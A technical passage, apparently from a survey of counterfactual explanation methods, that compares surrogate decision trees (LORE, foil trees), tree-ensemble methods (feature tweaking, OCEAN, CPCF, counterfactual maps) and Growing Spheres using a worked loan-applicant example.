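Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a list of conditions, and everyone who meets them all gets that leaf's decision. To find counterfactuals, a method looks up the leaves with the desired decision and finds the conditions on each path that the applicant doesn't yet meet. A tree with 20 leaves has at most 19 such paths, so this takes almost no time. If the black box is itself a single tree, the counterfactuals can be read exactly from its own leaves, without a surrogate.

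The simplest surrogate is a single global tree, trained on reference data with the black box's decisions as labels and used to explain every decision. TBCE, which uses such a tree, ranks the approving leaves by how many conditions the applicant fails, then returns the nearest real example in each leaf. However, a tree must be large to imitate a complicated model everywhere.

LORE (local rule-based explanations) trains a new, smaller tree for each person. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, describe the procedure, which for a refused loan applicant works as follows:

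1. Generate about 500 synthetic people who resemble the applicant and whom the black box also refuses, and about 500 whom it approves.
2. Train a decision tree on these neighbours, using the black box's decisions as labels.
3. Follow the applicant's path through the tree. Its conditions form the *factual rule*, which explains the refusal.
4. Count the conditions she fails on each path to approval. The paths with the fewest become the *counterfactual rules*.
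5. Turn each counterfactual rule into a specific counterfactual by moving each failing feature just past its threshold.

The first step uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of the applicant, mixes and mutates them over ten generations, and keeps those with the highest fitness. For the approved half, a candidate's fitness is 1 minus its distance from the applicant (on a scale from 0 to 1), plus 1 if the black box approves it. Candidates identical to the applicant lose a point. Any approved candidate therefore scores higher than any refused one, and the closest approved candidate scores highest. This concentrates the neighbours around the nearby decision boundary, where examples are most useful for training the tree.

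Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a clerk of 22 who earns 800 and has no car. Their example tree has four paths to approval. On two of them she fails only one condition, either an income above 900 or a different job. On the other two she fails two conditions, including being over 25. LORE keeps the first two paths because they have the fewest unmet conditions. These are not necessarily the easiest to follow, since changing jobs and earning another 101 each count as one condition.

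LORE needs the black box's decisions and the distribution of each feature, but not the black box's probabilities or training data. With two populations of 500 over ten generations, it makes about 10,000 queries per explanation. Guidotti and colleagues assume unlimited queries, which they consider realistic in a court case or when a company tests its own product. A rejected applicant with access only to the bank's online form couldn't make that many queries herself.

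LORE also assumes that the decision boundary is likely to be simple near any one person, even if it is complicated overall. The loan model shows that whether a boundary counts as simple depends on the surrogate used to approximate it.

### Two rules for the loan applicant

The small tree from the first section, which fits the applicant and the four reference customers, grants a loan when debt is at most 7 or income is above 42. The applicant fails one condition on each path, so LORE's procedure would return both rules:

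| Counterfactual rule | Income, debt | Scaled cost | Real score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 7 or less | 30, 7 | 0.6 | −0.4 | refused |
| Income above 42 | just over 42, 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 | granted |

The cheaper rule fails, as it had to, because no valid change costs less than 1.0.

The thresholds depend more on gaps in the data than on the bank. The debt threshold of 7 is halfway between customer A's debt of 4 and everyone else's 10, and the income threshold of 42 is halfway between D's income of 39 and B's 45. Any debt threshold from 4 to just under 10 would sort these five people equally well. C4.5, the tree-building algorithm in the original LORE, lowers each threshold to a value in the data, here 4 and 39. The bank would grant the loan at a debt of 4 but refuse it at an income just over 39, so changing the tree-building algorithm has reversed which of the two rules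 works.

LORE's thousand neighbours would narrow these gaps, but a second problem would remain. The bank's boundary is a straight, sloping line, on which each extra thousand of debt requires two thousand more in income. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the slope with steps. Suppose one step approves everyone earning between 28 and 32 who has a debt of 5 or less. Someone earning 32 who cuts her debt to 5 could have kept a debt of 6, while someone earning 28 who does the same is still refused, because the bank's limit at her income is 4.

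Both problems are reasons to check each answer against the black box. An answer it refuses can still be useful, because the tree may split on a good feature at the wrong threshold. Lowering the applicant's debt from 7 to 6 and then to 5 finds the best counterfactual with two more queries, and moving the income back from 42 towards 30 shows that 40 is enough. Lowering the debt further can't help someone with an income of 15, because the black box would refuse her even with no debt, though the tree approves her at a debt of 7.

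TBCE avoids the problem here by returning a real approved customer from each leaf, A and B, but matching A requires a change of 1.7 and matching B a change of 1.875. That loses most of the advantage over choosing the nearest approved customer.

### High fidelity and failed counterfactuals

The usual measure of a surrogate is *fidelity*, how well its predictions match the black box's. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on the Adult, Compas and German credit datasets, with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as black boxes. They also trained trees on neighbours from simpler sources. The table gives averages over all datasets and black boxes. Fidelity is an F1 score, and the other columns are rates of agreement between the tree and the black box.

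| Source of neighbours | Fidelity | Agreement on the person explained | Agreement on the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE's genetic algorithm | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest real examples | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.349 |
| Nearest real examples plus random ones | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.494 |
| The same, oversampled to balance the decisions | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.491 |

The last column matters most for recourse. Although LORE's trees matched the black box almost perfectly on their neighbours, the black box didn't give about four in ten of the resulting counterfactuals the decision the tree predicted.

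The two results are compatible. Guidotti and colleagues measured fidelity on the same neighbours they used to train the tree, and most of those lie some way from its thresholds. LORE places the counterfactual right at a threshold, where a slightly misplaced boundary changes the decision. If the tree's steps cut across the real boundary as they do in the loan example, one would expect the counterfactual to fail close to half the time. Points deeper inside the approving leaves did better, with an F1 score of 0.756 for all the neighbours that the counterfactual rules covered. In the loan example, the rule "debt of 7 or less" is right for our applicant at any debt up to 5, but LORE would choose 7.

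The middle column shows that in about 4% of cases, LORE's tree and the black box made different predictions for the person in question, so the factual rule explained a decision that the black box hadn't made.

Local trees had higher fidelity than a single global tree. On the German data, the global tree scored 0.571 and the local trees averaged 0.988. On Compas, a global tree 12 levels deep scored 0.935, and local trees with an average depth of under 5 scored 0.992. But the global tree had to fit the whole test set, while each local tree only had to fit its own neighbourhood. A fairer comparison is how often the trees agreed with the black box about the person being explained. On that measure the gap was smaller, especially on German, where the global tree scored 0.880 and the local trees 0.925. On Compas, the scores were 0.902 and 0.942.

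In the later journal version, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues report better counterfactuals from LORE, with 78% valid on German and 87% on Compas. These results leave out Adult and use slightly different search settings, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The method of Wachter and colleagues scored 31% and 80%, but the comparison is unfair to it because Guidotti and colleagues rewrote it as another fitness function for their genetic algorithm. The loop in the original method stops only when the black box's own prediction is close enough to the target, so with a suitable tolerance it can't return an invalid answer.

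### Foil trees

*Foil trees*, published a month after LORE, explain why a model made one decision (the *fact*) and not another (the *foil*). Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, train a tree to separate the foil from every other class, giving more weight to examples that resemble the person. They find the person's leaf and the foil leaf separated from it by the fewest decision nodes, remove the conditions shared by the paths to both leaves, and present the remaining conditions as the explanation.

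Counting nodes makes the explanation depend on the order of the tests. If the loan tree tests debt first, the nearest approving leaf is reached by earning over 42, which the bank would approve. If it tests income first, the nearest approving leaf is reached with a debt of 7 or less, which the bank would refuse. Both trees make identical predictions, and nothing in the data on the five people favours either tree. LORE counts unmet conditions instead, so it returns both rules whichever test comes first.

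van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that the nearest foil leaf may cover few examples or misclassify many of them. They suggest favouring more accurate leaves, even if this makes the explanation longer, but left the idea for future work.

Across three small datasets and four types of model, foil-tree explanations had an average of 1.33 conditions. Average fidelity was 0.93, measured on separate test data, which is a stricter test than LORE's. The paper doesn't report how often following an explanation would produce the foil. On the diabetes data, some explanations for three of the four models were empty, probably because the tree had already put the person in a foil leaf.

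In the published example, the model has classified a flower as Setosa, and the explanation is that a Versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. The petal condition is backwards, because Setosa petals in the Iris dataset are at most 0.6 cm wide and Versicolor petals are at least 1.0 cm. The rule is plain enough that anyone who knows the flowers can spot the mistake, but a loan applicant usually doesn't know enough about the bank's model to spot a similar one.

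The same caution applies to audits. One of LORE's explanations for the Compas reoffending data has a factual rule that includes "race = African-American" and a counterfactual rule that changes only the race. This gives an auditor a clearer lead than a list of feature weights. But the race condition might exist only in the tree, so the explanation is evidence of bias only if the black box predicts a lower risk when the auditor changes the race in the original record.

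Later work adds some protection. *Tribe or Not?* (2023) uses a foil tree to explain how a model sorts tweets into groups. It shows each rule with a real tweet from the foil leaf, chosen because it is similar to the original and correctly classified. *ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the black box agrees with the tree there. This is more informative than one average for the whole tree, but it needs enough examples per leaf. In the loan tree, the leaf for debts of 7 or less contains only customer A, so its estimated confidence of 100% is based on one example.

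### Merging trees for stability

Because LORE generates its neighbours at random, two runs can give the same person different rules. In the 2018 experiments, the features in the factual rules from ten runs overlapped by 69% to 87% on average, depending on the dataset and the model.

In *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models*, Guidotti and colleagues reduce this randomness by generating five neighbourhoods, training a tree on each and merging the five trees into one. Instead of merging the trees, they also tried relabelling the neighbours with the five trees' predictions and training a final tree on the combined data.

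| | Original LORE | Merged trees | Retrained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability between similar people | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Instability between runs on one person | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Share of neighbours the factual rule covers | 0.492 | 0.742 | 0.485 |
| Precision of the factual rule | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.998 |

Precision is the share of covered neighbours to which the black box gives the rule's decision. Merging produces broader rules that are wrong much more often, which Guidotti and colleagues consider a good trade-off. The retrained tree looks better for anyone relying on the rule, since it is almost as stable and loses no precision. The merged trees' figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. A rule that covers 74% of the neighbours and is wrong on 23% of those would make the tree wrong on roughly 17% of all neighbours, which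 doesn't fit a fidelity of 0.992.

The instability scores are also limited because they record which features appear in an explanation but not the thresholds. They treat "a debt of 4 or less" and "a debt of 7 or less" as the same explanation, even though one would get the applicant a loan and the other would lead to another refusal.

The revised LORE also starts again if its tree disagrees with the black box about the person whose decision is being explained. It then queries the black box with each counterfactual and discards any that don't change the decision. Users can also set constraints on what may change. On the Adult dataset, fixing age, race, sex, marital status and native country cut the average number of counterfactual rules from 2.9 to 1.8 and raised the average number of changes from 1.3 to 2.2. An explanation takes more than five minutes on average, though generating the neighbourhoods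 in parallel would shorten this.

### Splits that follow the real boundary

LORE can in principle use trees whose tests combine several features, which could prevent some of these errors. In the loan example, a single test of whether income minus twice the debt is at least 20 reproduces the bank's model exactly. But it is hard to know which combination to test when the model is a black box.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, applied surrogate trees to optimisation problems with whole-number decisions, such as where to open health-care facilities at the lowest cost. Residents of a district without a facility might ask how much local demand would have to change for the optimal plan to include one. The counterfactual changes the parameters of the problem instead of a person's features. It is "weak" because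 it only requires at least one optimal plan to have the desired property. Even when only one constraint can vary, finding the smallest such change is too hard for exact methods on problems of realistic size.

Goerigk and colleagues prove that the valid parameter values form a union of flat-sided regions. Under mild assumptions, the best counterfactual either leaves a constraint unchanged or moves it to the point where some candidate plan only just satisfies it. These points lie on flat boundaries that can be derived from the candidate plans, so the tree can split along them. In a small example with two adjustable coefficients, a₁ and a₂, the boundaries are a₁ = 7, a₂ = 7 and a₁ + a₂ = 10. A tree that tests one coefficient at a time could only approximate the third boundary with steps.

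The algorithm found good counterfactuals much faster than existing methods on facility location and knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit). It is still a heuristic because it trains the tree on random samples of the parameters, but it takes the positions of the splits from the problem itself rather than from the gaps between sampled points. LORE can't do this with query access alone, because a bank's decisions don't reveal the equations of its decision boundary.

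## Searching inside tree ensembles: feature tweaking and exact solvers

LORE has to estimate the black box's thresholds. If the black box is a tree ensemble and the bank can inspect it, a method can read the thresholds directly from the model. But many trees vote on each decision, so a change that wins one tree's vote may not win the others, and may lose votes that the applicant already had.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a forest of three trees, each with a single test:

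- Tree 1 votes to grant the loan if debt is at most 7.
- Tree 2 votes to grant it if income exceeds 36.
- Tree 3 votes to grant it if debt is at most 1.

The majority decides. Our applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, gets no votes.

### Changing one tree's vote

Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, try to win over one tree at a time and check whether the others follow:

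1. Take a tree that votes against the applicant and list its paths to approving leaves.
2. For each path, move the tested features just past their thresholds, by a small margin ε.
3. Run the altered input through the whole forest, and discard it if the majority still refuses.
4. Do this for every tree that voted against her, and return the cheapest candidate left.

For the loan applicant, ignoring the tiny margins, this produces three candidates:

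| Tree | Income, debt | Votes to grant | Decision | Scaled cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 7 | 1 | refused | 0.6 |
| 2 | 36, 10 | 1 | refused | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30, 1 | 2 | granted | 1.8 |

Feature tweaking therefore recommends that she cut her debt to 1. But an income just over 36 with a debt of 7 would win the votes of trees 1 and 2 at a cost of only 1.35. The method never tries this combination because no single tree tests for both changes.

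The debt of 1 works only because it also happens to satisfy tree 1. If tree 3 instead tested whether she had held her job for three years, and she hadn't, each candidate would get one vote. Feature tweaking would then return nothing, although the combination at 1.35 would still get her the loan.

### Advice for advertisers

Tolomei and colleagues tried the method on Yahoo Gemini, an advertising network. They collected 1,500 ads from a mobile app, each with at least 500 clicks, and counted an ad as high-quality if the average time people stayed on its landing page was above the median of about 62.5 seconds. They trained a forest of 1,000 trees to predict this from 45 features, such as the amount of text and the number of images. They didn't tweak features that an advertiser can't change, such as how long past visitors had stayed.

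The margin ε, measured in standard deviations of each feature, had a large effect on how many ads received any advice:

| ε | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads with a valid tweak | 58.5% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 63.2% |

A bigger step past one tree's threshold is more likely to cross other trees' thresholds too, which probably explains the rise. The final drop may come from steps that overshoot the region where the trees give the desired prediction. Bigger steps also generally made the changed example less similar to the original.

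With ε at 0.05, Yahoo's creative strategists, who help advertisers design their ads, rated 57.3% of the recommendations as helpful, 42.3% as unhelpful and 0.4% as impossible to carry out. These ratings are weak evidence. Two strategists assessed each page and agreed 60.4% of the time, but random ratings in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. The strategists were also judging whether the advice was likely to help, not measuring whether visitors stayed longer on a changed page.

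The most common recommendation was to lower the ratio of text length to number of links. Tolomei and colleagues interpret this as a warning against filling a page with links. But lowering the ratio as they define it means having more links for the same amount of text, so either the definition or the interpretation seems backwards.

### Exact answers for a single tree

Tolomei and colleagues point out that the problem has an optimal solution when the forest has only one tree. Checking every approving path is then enough, because no other trees vote. But Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, report that feature tweaking was not optimal on single trees in their experiments.

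A likely reason is that the published formula moves every feature on the path to its threshold, even features that already pass their tests. The small tree from the first section approves anyone with a debt of 7 or less, and otherwise anyone with an income above 42. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 could be approved by raising her income to just above 42, at a cost of 0.25. The path to that leaf includes the test "debt above 7", which she already passes, but the formula still lowers her debt to just above 7. This raises the cost of the path to 4.85, so feature tweaking instead recommends cutting her debt to 7, at a cost of 4.6.

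Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada avoid this by finding the closest point inside each approving leaf and keeping the best one. In an ordinary tree, a leaf sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, either of which may be infinite. The closest value is the median of the lower limit, the upper limit and the person's current value. For the leaf just described, the median of 40, 42 and infinity gives an income of 42, and the median of 30, 7 and infinity leaves the debt at 30.

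The same approach works for *oblique trees*, whose tests combine several features. Finding the closest point in a leaf then means solving a small linear or quadratic program, which standard software does quickly. The single test on income minus twice the debt, which reproduces the bank's original formula, is itself an oblique tree, so this method would find the debt of 5 exactly. The method also finds the best answer in each approving leaf, so it can give the applicant some alternatives without extra computation.

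### From leaves to rectangles

In a forest, the regions to check are the areas where every tree's vote stays the same. The three thresholds in the loan forest divide the possible incomes and debts into six rectangles:

| Income | Debt | Votes to grant | Cost of the closest approved point |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 36 | above 7 | 0 | refused |
| up to 36 | above 1, up to 7 | 1 | refused |
| up to 36 | up to 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
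| above 36 | above 7 | 1 | refused |
| above 36 | above 1, up to 7 | 2 | 1.35 |
| above 36 | up to 1 | 3 | 2.55 |

Checking all six rectangles finds the optimum at 1.35, which feature tweaking missed. Real forests have far too many rectangles to check. A forest of 100 trees of depth 5 can contain 3,100 tests. If ten features share them equally and no thresholds coincide, the grid has about 8.5 × 10^24 cells. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

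### How a solver proves that an answer is the best

Exact solvers avoid listing the rectangles by describing the forest as a set of constraints and ruling out large parts of the search at once. (They also minimise a cost, so it is debatable whether they belong in the decision-tree family.) CPCF, which Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, introduced in May 2026, has a particularly simple description:

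- An *interval variable* for each numerical feature records which interval between neighbouring thresholds the counterfactual falls in. In the loan forest, income has two intervals and debt has three.
- A *leaf variable* for each leaf is 1 if the counterfactual reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Exactly one leaf in each tree must be 1.
- Each leaf variable restricts the intervals. If the counterfactual reaches tree 1's approving leaf, for example, its debt must lie in one of the two lower intervals.
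- A *vote constraint* requires the desired decision to win.
- Each interval has a cost, which is the distance from the applicant's value to the interval's nearest edge. The solver minimises the total.

Using intervals loses nothing, because the forest treats all values within an interval in the same way.

Suppose the solver first finds the counterfactual with a debt of 1, at a distance of 1.8, and then looks for a closer one. Any counterfactual with a debt of 1 or less has a distance of at least 1.8, so the solver can rule out tree 3's approval. Trees 1 and 2 must then both approve, which requires lowering the debt to 7 and raising the income above 36, at a distance of 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35. No other combination remains, so this is the closest counterfactual. In a large forest, the solver repeats this reasoning many times and stops when it has shown that no closer counterfactual exists than the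 best it has found.

### MACE, OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF

MACE, which Karimi and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns the search into a series of yes/no questions. For each one, a logic solver determines whether any valid counterfactual lies within a certain distance of the input. MACE narrows the range containing the smallest such distance until it reaches a chosen precision.

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents OCEAN, which uses mixed-integer programming to minimise a cost under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. OCEAN treats the counterfactual as one unit of flow that enters each tree at the root and exits at a single leaf. One yes/no variable for each level of the tree sends the flow left or right, so a tree with 32 leaves needs only five. On forests of 100 trees with a depth of 5, OCEAN averaged 0.5 to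 3 seconds per explanation across eight datasets. MACE took 16 to 41 seconds on four of them and exceeded the 15-minute limit on the other four.

Raevskaya and Lehtonen's 2025 method uses *MaxSAT*. It divides the problem into hard rules, which the answer must satisfy, and soft rules, which it can break for a penalty. For the loan applicant, the soft rules would be to keep the debt above 7 (penalty 0.6), keep the debt above 1 (1.2) and keep the income at or below 36 (0.75). Cutting the debt to 1 breaks both debt rules, for a total penalty of 1.8.

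Khouna and colleagues compared all three with CPCF on ten datasets. The standard test used ensembles of 100 trees with a depth of 5, and each solver had 15 minutes per explanation. For each type of ensemble, they explained 50 decisions per dataset in each of five repetitions, or 2,500 in total. Since every exact method should reach the same minimum cost, the comparison is mainly about speed. The best choice depended on the ensemble:

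| Situation | Solver that tends to be fastest |
|---|---|
| Moderately sized forests in which each tree casts one whole vote | MaxSAT |
| Forests that add up the trees' scores, and boosted trees | CPCF |
| Ensembles that add up scores, with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, when setup time doesn't count | OCEAN |

MaxSAT works well when the decision is a count of votes, because its rules are all true or false, but it needs many more rules to add up fractional scores. CPCF instead multiplies the scores by a billion and rounds them to whole numbers. CPCF proved its answer optimal in almost every case where trees contribute scores. MACE was fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons and can't handle boosted trees.

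Khouna and colleagues derived these simplified recommendations by fitting a small decision diagram to their results. The diagram picked the fastest solver in about 88% of those same results, but it might do worse on new datasets.

Setup time also makes published speeds hard to compare. On forests that add up scores, CPCF's median times ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9, but these include building the constraints for each query. Without that step, the two solvers took about the same time. A bank that can build the constraints once and reuse them for thousands of applicants therefore has less reason to choose CPCF over OCEAN. If the bank can't wait for proof that an answer is optimal, CPCF is still more useful because it usually finds good provisional answers sooner. MaxSAT and MACE gave no provisional answers in these tests.

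### The closest answer may still be implausible

These solvers guarantee only that the cost is minimal, so their counterfactuals can still lie where the forest had few training examples. OCEAN and CPCF can exclude such regions with an *isolation forest*, a set of trees that split the data at random. A few splits are usually enough to separate an unusual point from the rest, so a short average path through the trees marks an outlier. The solver adds these trees to the problem and requires the counterfactual's average path to meet a minimum length. Both studies trained the isolation forest on examples of the desired class and set this minimum so that about 10% of them counted as outliers.

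Without this constraint, between 18% and 96% of CPCF's optimal answers were plausible, depending on the dataset. The table shows five of the ten datasets, with median times for forests that add up scores:

| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint (CPCF) | CPCF without / with it | OCEAN without / with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 18% | 1.6 s / 18.5 s | 20.2 s / 78.5 s |
| Breast cancer | 22% | 1.9 s / 16.5 s | 7.2 s / 38.0 s |
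| Spambase (spam emails) | 50% | 11.6 s / 43.4 s | 61.9 s / 106.7 s |
| German credit | 68% | 3.4 s / 12.2 s | 13.9 s / 50.7 s |
| Adult (income) | 96% | 4.6 s / 10.9 s | 10.3 s / 27.0 s |

The constraint made CPCF 2.4 to 11.4 times slower across the ten datasets, though its median time never exceeded 44 seconds. With the constraint, all the answers counted as plausible, but, as with PPCEF, only because the test used the same model as the constraint.

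The share of plausible answers also depends on how a study defines and tests plausibility. On a dataset of credit card defaults, Parmentier and Vidal found that none of OCEAN's unconstrained answers were plausible, while Khouna and colleagues found that 70% were. The earlier study explained only 20 decisions per dataset, always with the same target class, and calculated path lengths slightly differently.

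Plausible counterfactuals can be much further from the original input. In the 2021 experiments, requiring plausibility raised the average distance on the German credit data from 0.09 to 1.13. Parmentier and Vidal don't regard this as a trade-off, because a misleading counterfactual may not help anyone who reaches it. Their argument is good when the aim is to advise applicants, but not when it is to audit the model.

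### Counterfactual maps

OCEAN and CPCF solve a new problem for each applicant, whereas *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, February 2026) does most of the computation once for each model. The method first converts the forest into non-overlapping rectangles that give exactly the same decisions, merging neighbouring rectangles where possible. Merging can reduce the loan forest's six rectangles to four, because the forest approves everyone with an income above 36 and a debt of 7 or less, and refuses everyone with a debt above 7.

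RF-OCSE, which Fernández and colleagues published in 2020, also merges a random forest into a single tree, and returns whole regions of counterfactuals instead of single points. But Khouna and colleagues class it as a heuristic because they regard its tree as an approximation of the forest. Counterfactual maps use an exact conversion instead.

The next step groups the rectangles for each decision into a *KD-tree*, which stores nearby rectangles together inside larger boxes. To explain a refusal, the search opens the closest boxes first. No rectangle can be closer than the box that contains it, so the search can stop once the next box is further away than the best rectangle found, and its answer is provably optimal.

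The table compares the maps with OCEAN on forests of 100 trees of depth 5. The times per answer are averages over 1,000 queries.

| Dataset | Preparing the map | Time per answer (map) | Time per answer (OCEAN) | Memory for the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 0.2 s | 1.4 ms | 0.6 s | 0.02 MB |
| FICO (home loans) | 0.9 s | 18 ms | 1.3 s | 5 MB |
| Seeds | 120 s | 8.5 ms | 5.1 s | 1.1 GB |
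| Diabetes | 468 s | 32 ms | 43 s | 3.2 GB |
| Breast cancer | 557 s | 45 ms | 1.1 s | 1.8 GB |

Based on these averages, preparing the map saves time overall after about 11 explanations on the diabetes data, but only after about 500 on the breast cancer data.

A map also shows how advice varies across applicants. In the loan forest, among applicants with a debt above 7 and an income of at most 36, those earning more than 26.4 do best to raise their income to just over 36 and cut their debt to 7, while those earning less do best to keep their income the same and cut their debt to 1. Applicants earning 26 and 27 would therefore get very different advice, even from a perfect solver. Optimal explanations are stable only when the same case is explained repeatedly and has a single best answer, which limits Parmentier and Vidal's argument that optimality makes results stable. For one tissue sample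 in the breast cancer data, OCEAN and the map returned different counterfactuals with the same cost of 8.

### How far the heuristics fall short

With exact answers, we can measure how much distance other methods add. Khouna and colleagues tested feature tweaking, DiCE and LIRE on the same forests. LIRE considers only *live regions*, the rectangles that contain at least one training example. Suppose the only approved customer in the loan data earned 40 and had no debt. LIRE would move the applicant to the nearest corner of that customer's rectangle, an income just over 36 with a debt of 1, which is a distance of 2.55 instead of 1.35.

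In the table, a distance of 2 means that a method's valid answers were on average twice as far away as the optimum.

| Dataset | Feature tweaking: no valid answer | Feature tweaking: distance | LIRE: distance | DiCE: no valid answer | DiCE: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 41.4% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 15.1% | 1.0 |
| FICO | 63.0% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 16.6% | 1.3 |
| Seeds | 78.5% | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.0% | 4.8 |
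| Diabetes | 79.3% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| Breast cancer | 93.2% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2% | 2.8 |

LIRE always found a valid answer. Feature tweaking's average distances look better than they should because they exclude the cases where it failed. On the breast cancer data, going from 5 trees to 100 raised its failure rate from 69% to 93% but lowered its average distance from 2.4 to 1.6, probably because only the easy cases were left. Its failure rates here were mostly higher than in the advertising experiment, where it found no valid tweak for between 23% and 42% of ads.

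Parmentier and Vidal had found larger gaps. On six datasets, feature tweaking's answers were 1.4 to 31.7 times as far away as the optimum, and it was slower than OCEAN on all six. It found no answers on the other two datasets. The two studies used different implementations and prepared the data differently, which may explain why the ratio on Compas was 4.5 in their study and 1.0 in the other. Vidal is an author of both, so an independent comparison would be useful. In both studies, though, feature tweaking often missed answers that exist.

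The extra distance isn't always a mistake. LIRE's restriction keeps its answers near real data, but the tests didn't score this. DiCE is meant to return varied sets, and it had to sample at random here because forests have no gradient. For one breast cancer sample that the forest classified as malignant, the closest benign counterfactual lowered four measurements by one point each. LIRE's answer changed the measurements by 13 points in total and DiCE's by 15, mostly by lowering one measurement, "bare nuclei", by eight or nine points. Someone reading either answer might conclude that this measurement decided the diagnosis, although the closest counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

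### The limits of preprocessing

The number of rectangles can grow exponentially with the depth of the forest, and numerical features make this worse because they create many different thresholds. The Seeds dataset has 210 examples and seven features, all numerical, and its search structure had about 1.6 million nodes. The FICO dataset has over 10,000 examples, but its features are all categorical or binary, and its search structure had fewer than 5,000 nodes.

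The five datasets each had at most nine numerical or ordered features, whereas CPCF's tests included Spambase, which has 57. It is therefore unclear whether a map would be practical for a bank with dozens of financial measurements per customer. Khouna and colleagues say that extracting the rectangles is the main bottleneck. They suggest using approximate maps with guaranteed error limits, or keeping a solver such as OCEAN for the few cases that a map can't handle.

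The bank can change the cost of altering each feature, or set it high enough to rule out changes to a fixed feature, without rebuilding the map. But whenever it retrains the forest, it has to extract the rectangles again.

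## Sampling outwards and removing words: Growing Spheres and SEDC

Most heuristic methods can't guarantee an optimal solution, as an exact solver can, but they only need to query the model. Growing Spheres samples random points at increasing distances from the query instance, while SEDC removes words from a document until its classification changes.

### How hard is the exact problem?

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) argue for such shortcuts on theoretical grounds in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They first collect earlier results on whether an algorithm can find the closest counterfactual in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

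| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single decision trees, perceptrons (linear yes/no models), monotonic classifiers | possible in polynomial time |
| ReLU neural networks, tree ensembles, ensembles of perceptrons, nearest-neighbour models with yes/no features | NP-hard |

The bank's original formula is linear, which is why we could solve it by hand.

Artelt and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' loss within even an exponential factor of the minimum, unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. This result holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no features.

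The proof encodes 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions, as a model. Artelt and colleagues build a network that outputs 0 if its inputs satisfy every condition and at least some huge number M otherwise, then request a counterfactual with an output of 0. Any other output adds at least M² to the loss, which is more than the exponential factor allows. An algorithm guaranteed to stay within that factor would therefore have to solve 3-SAT.

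So the difficulty in these models is finding any valid counterfactual. A bank with approved customers on file already has valid counterfactuals. If there are 20 yes/no features and distance is the number of changes, an approved customer differs from the applicant in at most 20 features, and the best counterfactual differs in at least one. The approved customer is therefore at most 20 times as far away as the best counterfactual, though finding the best one is still NP-hard.

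The theorems also describe the worst case, and some problems are easier. CPCF, for instance, took seconds to prove its answers optimal on forests of 100 trees. Artelt and colleagues leave open typical cases and most models with continuous features, and they suggest aiming for counterfactuals with reasonable properties instead of the best one.

### Shrinking and growing a sphere

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed Growing Spheres for people such as a physician who uses a diagnostic tool but knows nothing about its model or training data. It needs no reference data, and it uses only the model's decisions, not its probabilities:

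1. Sample points at random inside a sphere of radius η around the query instance.
2. If any of them gets the other decision, halve η and sample again. Repeat until none does.
3. Sample in layers of thickness η, moving outwards, until at least one point gets the other decision. Keep the closest such point.
4. Restore the feature with the smallest change to its original value, then the next smallest, and so on. Stop before the step that would bring back the original decision.

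The search halves the radius because a large first sphere may already extend well past the decision boundary. The description in the text is correct, but the published pseudocode mistakenly moves on to the next layer before sampling the first one, so it skips distances between η and 2η. If the search has just halved the radius, that is where it has already found points with the other decision.

The search aims to minimise the Euclidean distance plus γ times the number of changed features. Steps 1 to 3 deal with the distance and step 4 with the number of changes. Handling them one after the other is simple, but it can miss the lowest total, even on the loan model.

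### Two changes where one would do

Growing Spheres assumes that all features are on the same scale, so we divide the applicant's income by 8 and her debt by 5, their median absolute deviations. Suppose the first sphere has a radius of 2. That sphere and one of radius 1 contain approved points, but one of radius 0.5 doesn't. The search then samples the layer between 0.5 and 1. With enough samples, it finds a point very near an income of 33.9 and a debt of 7.0, the closest approved point in Euclidean distance (0.78). Its scaled cost is about 1.10.

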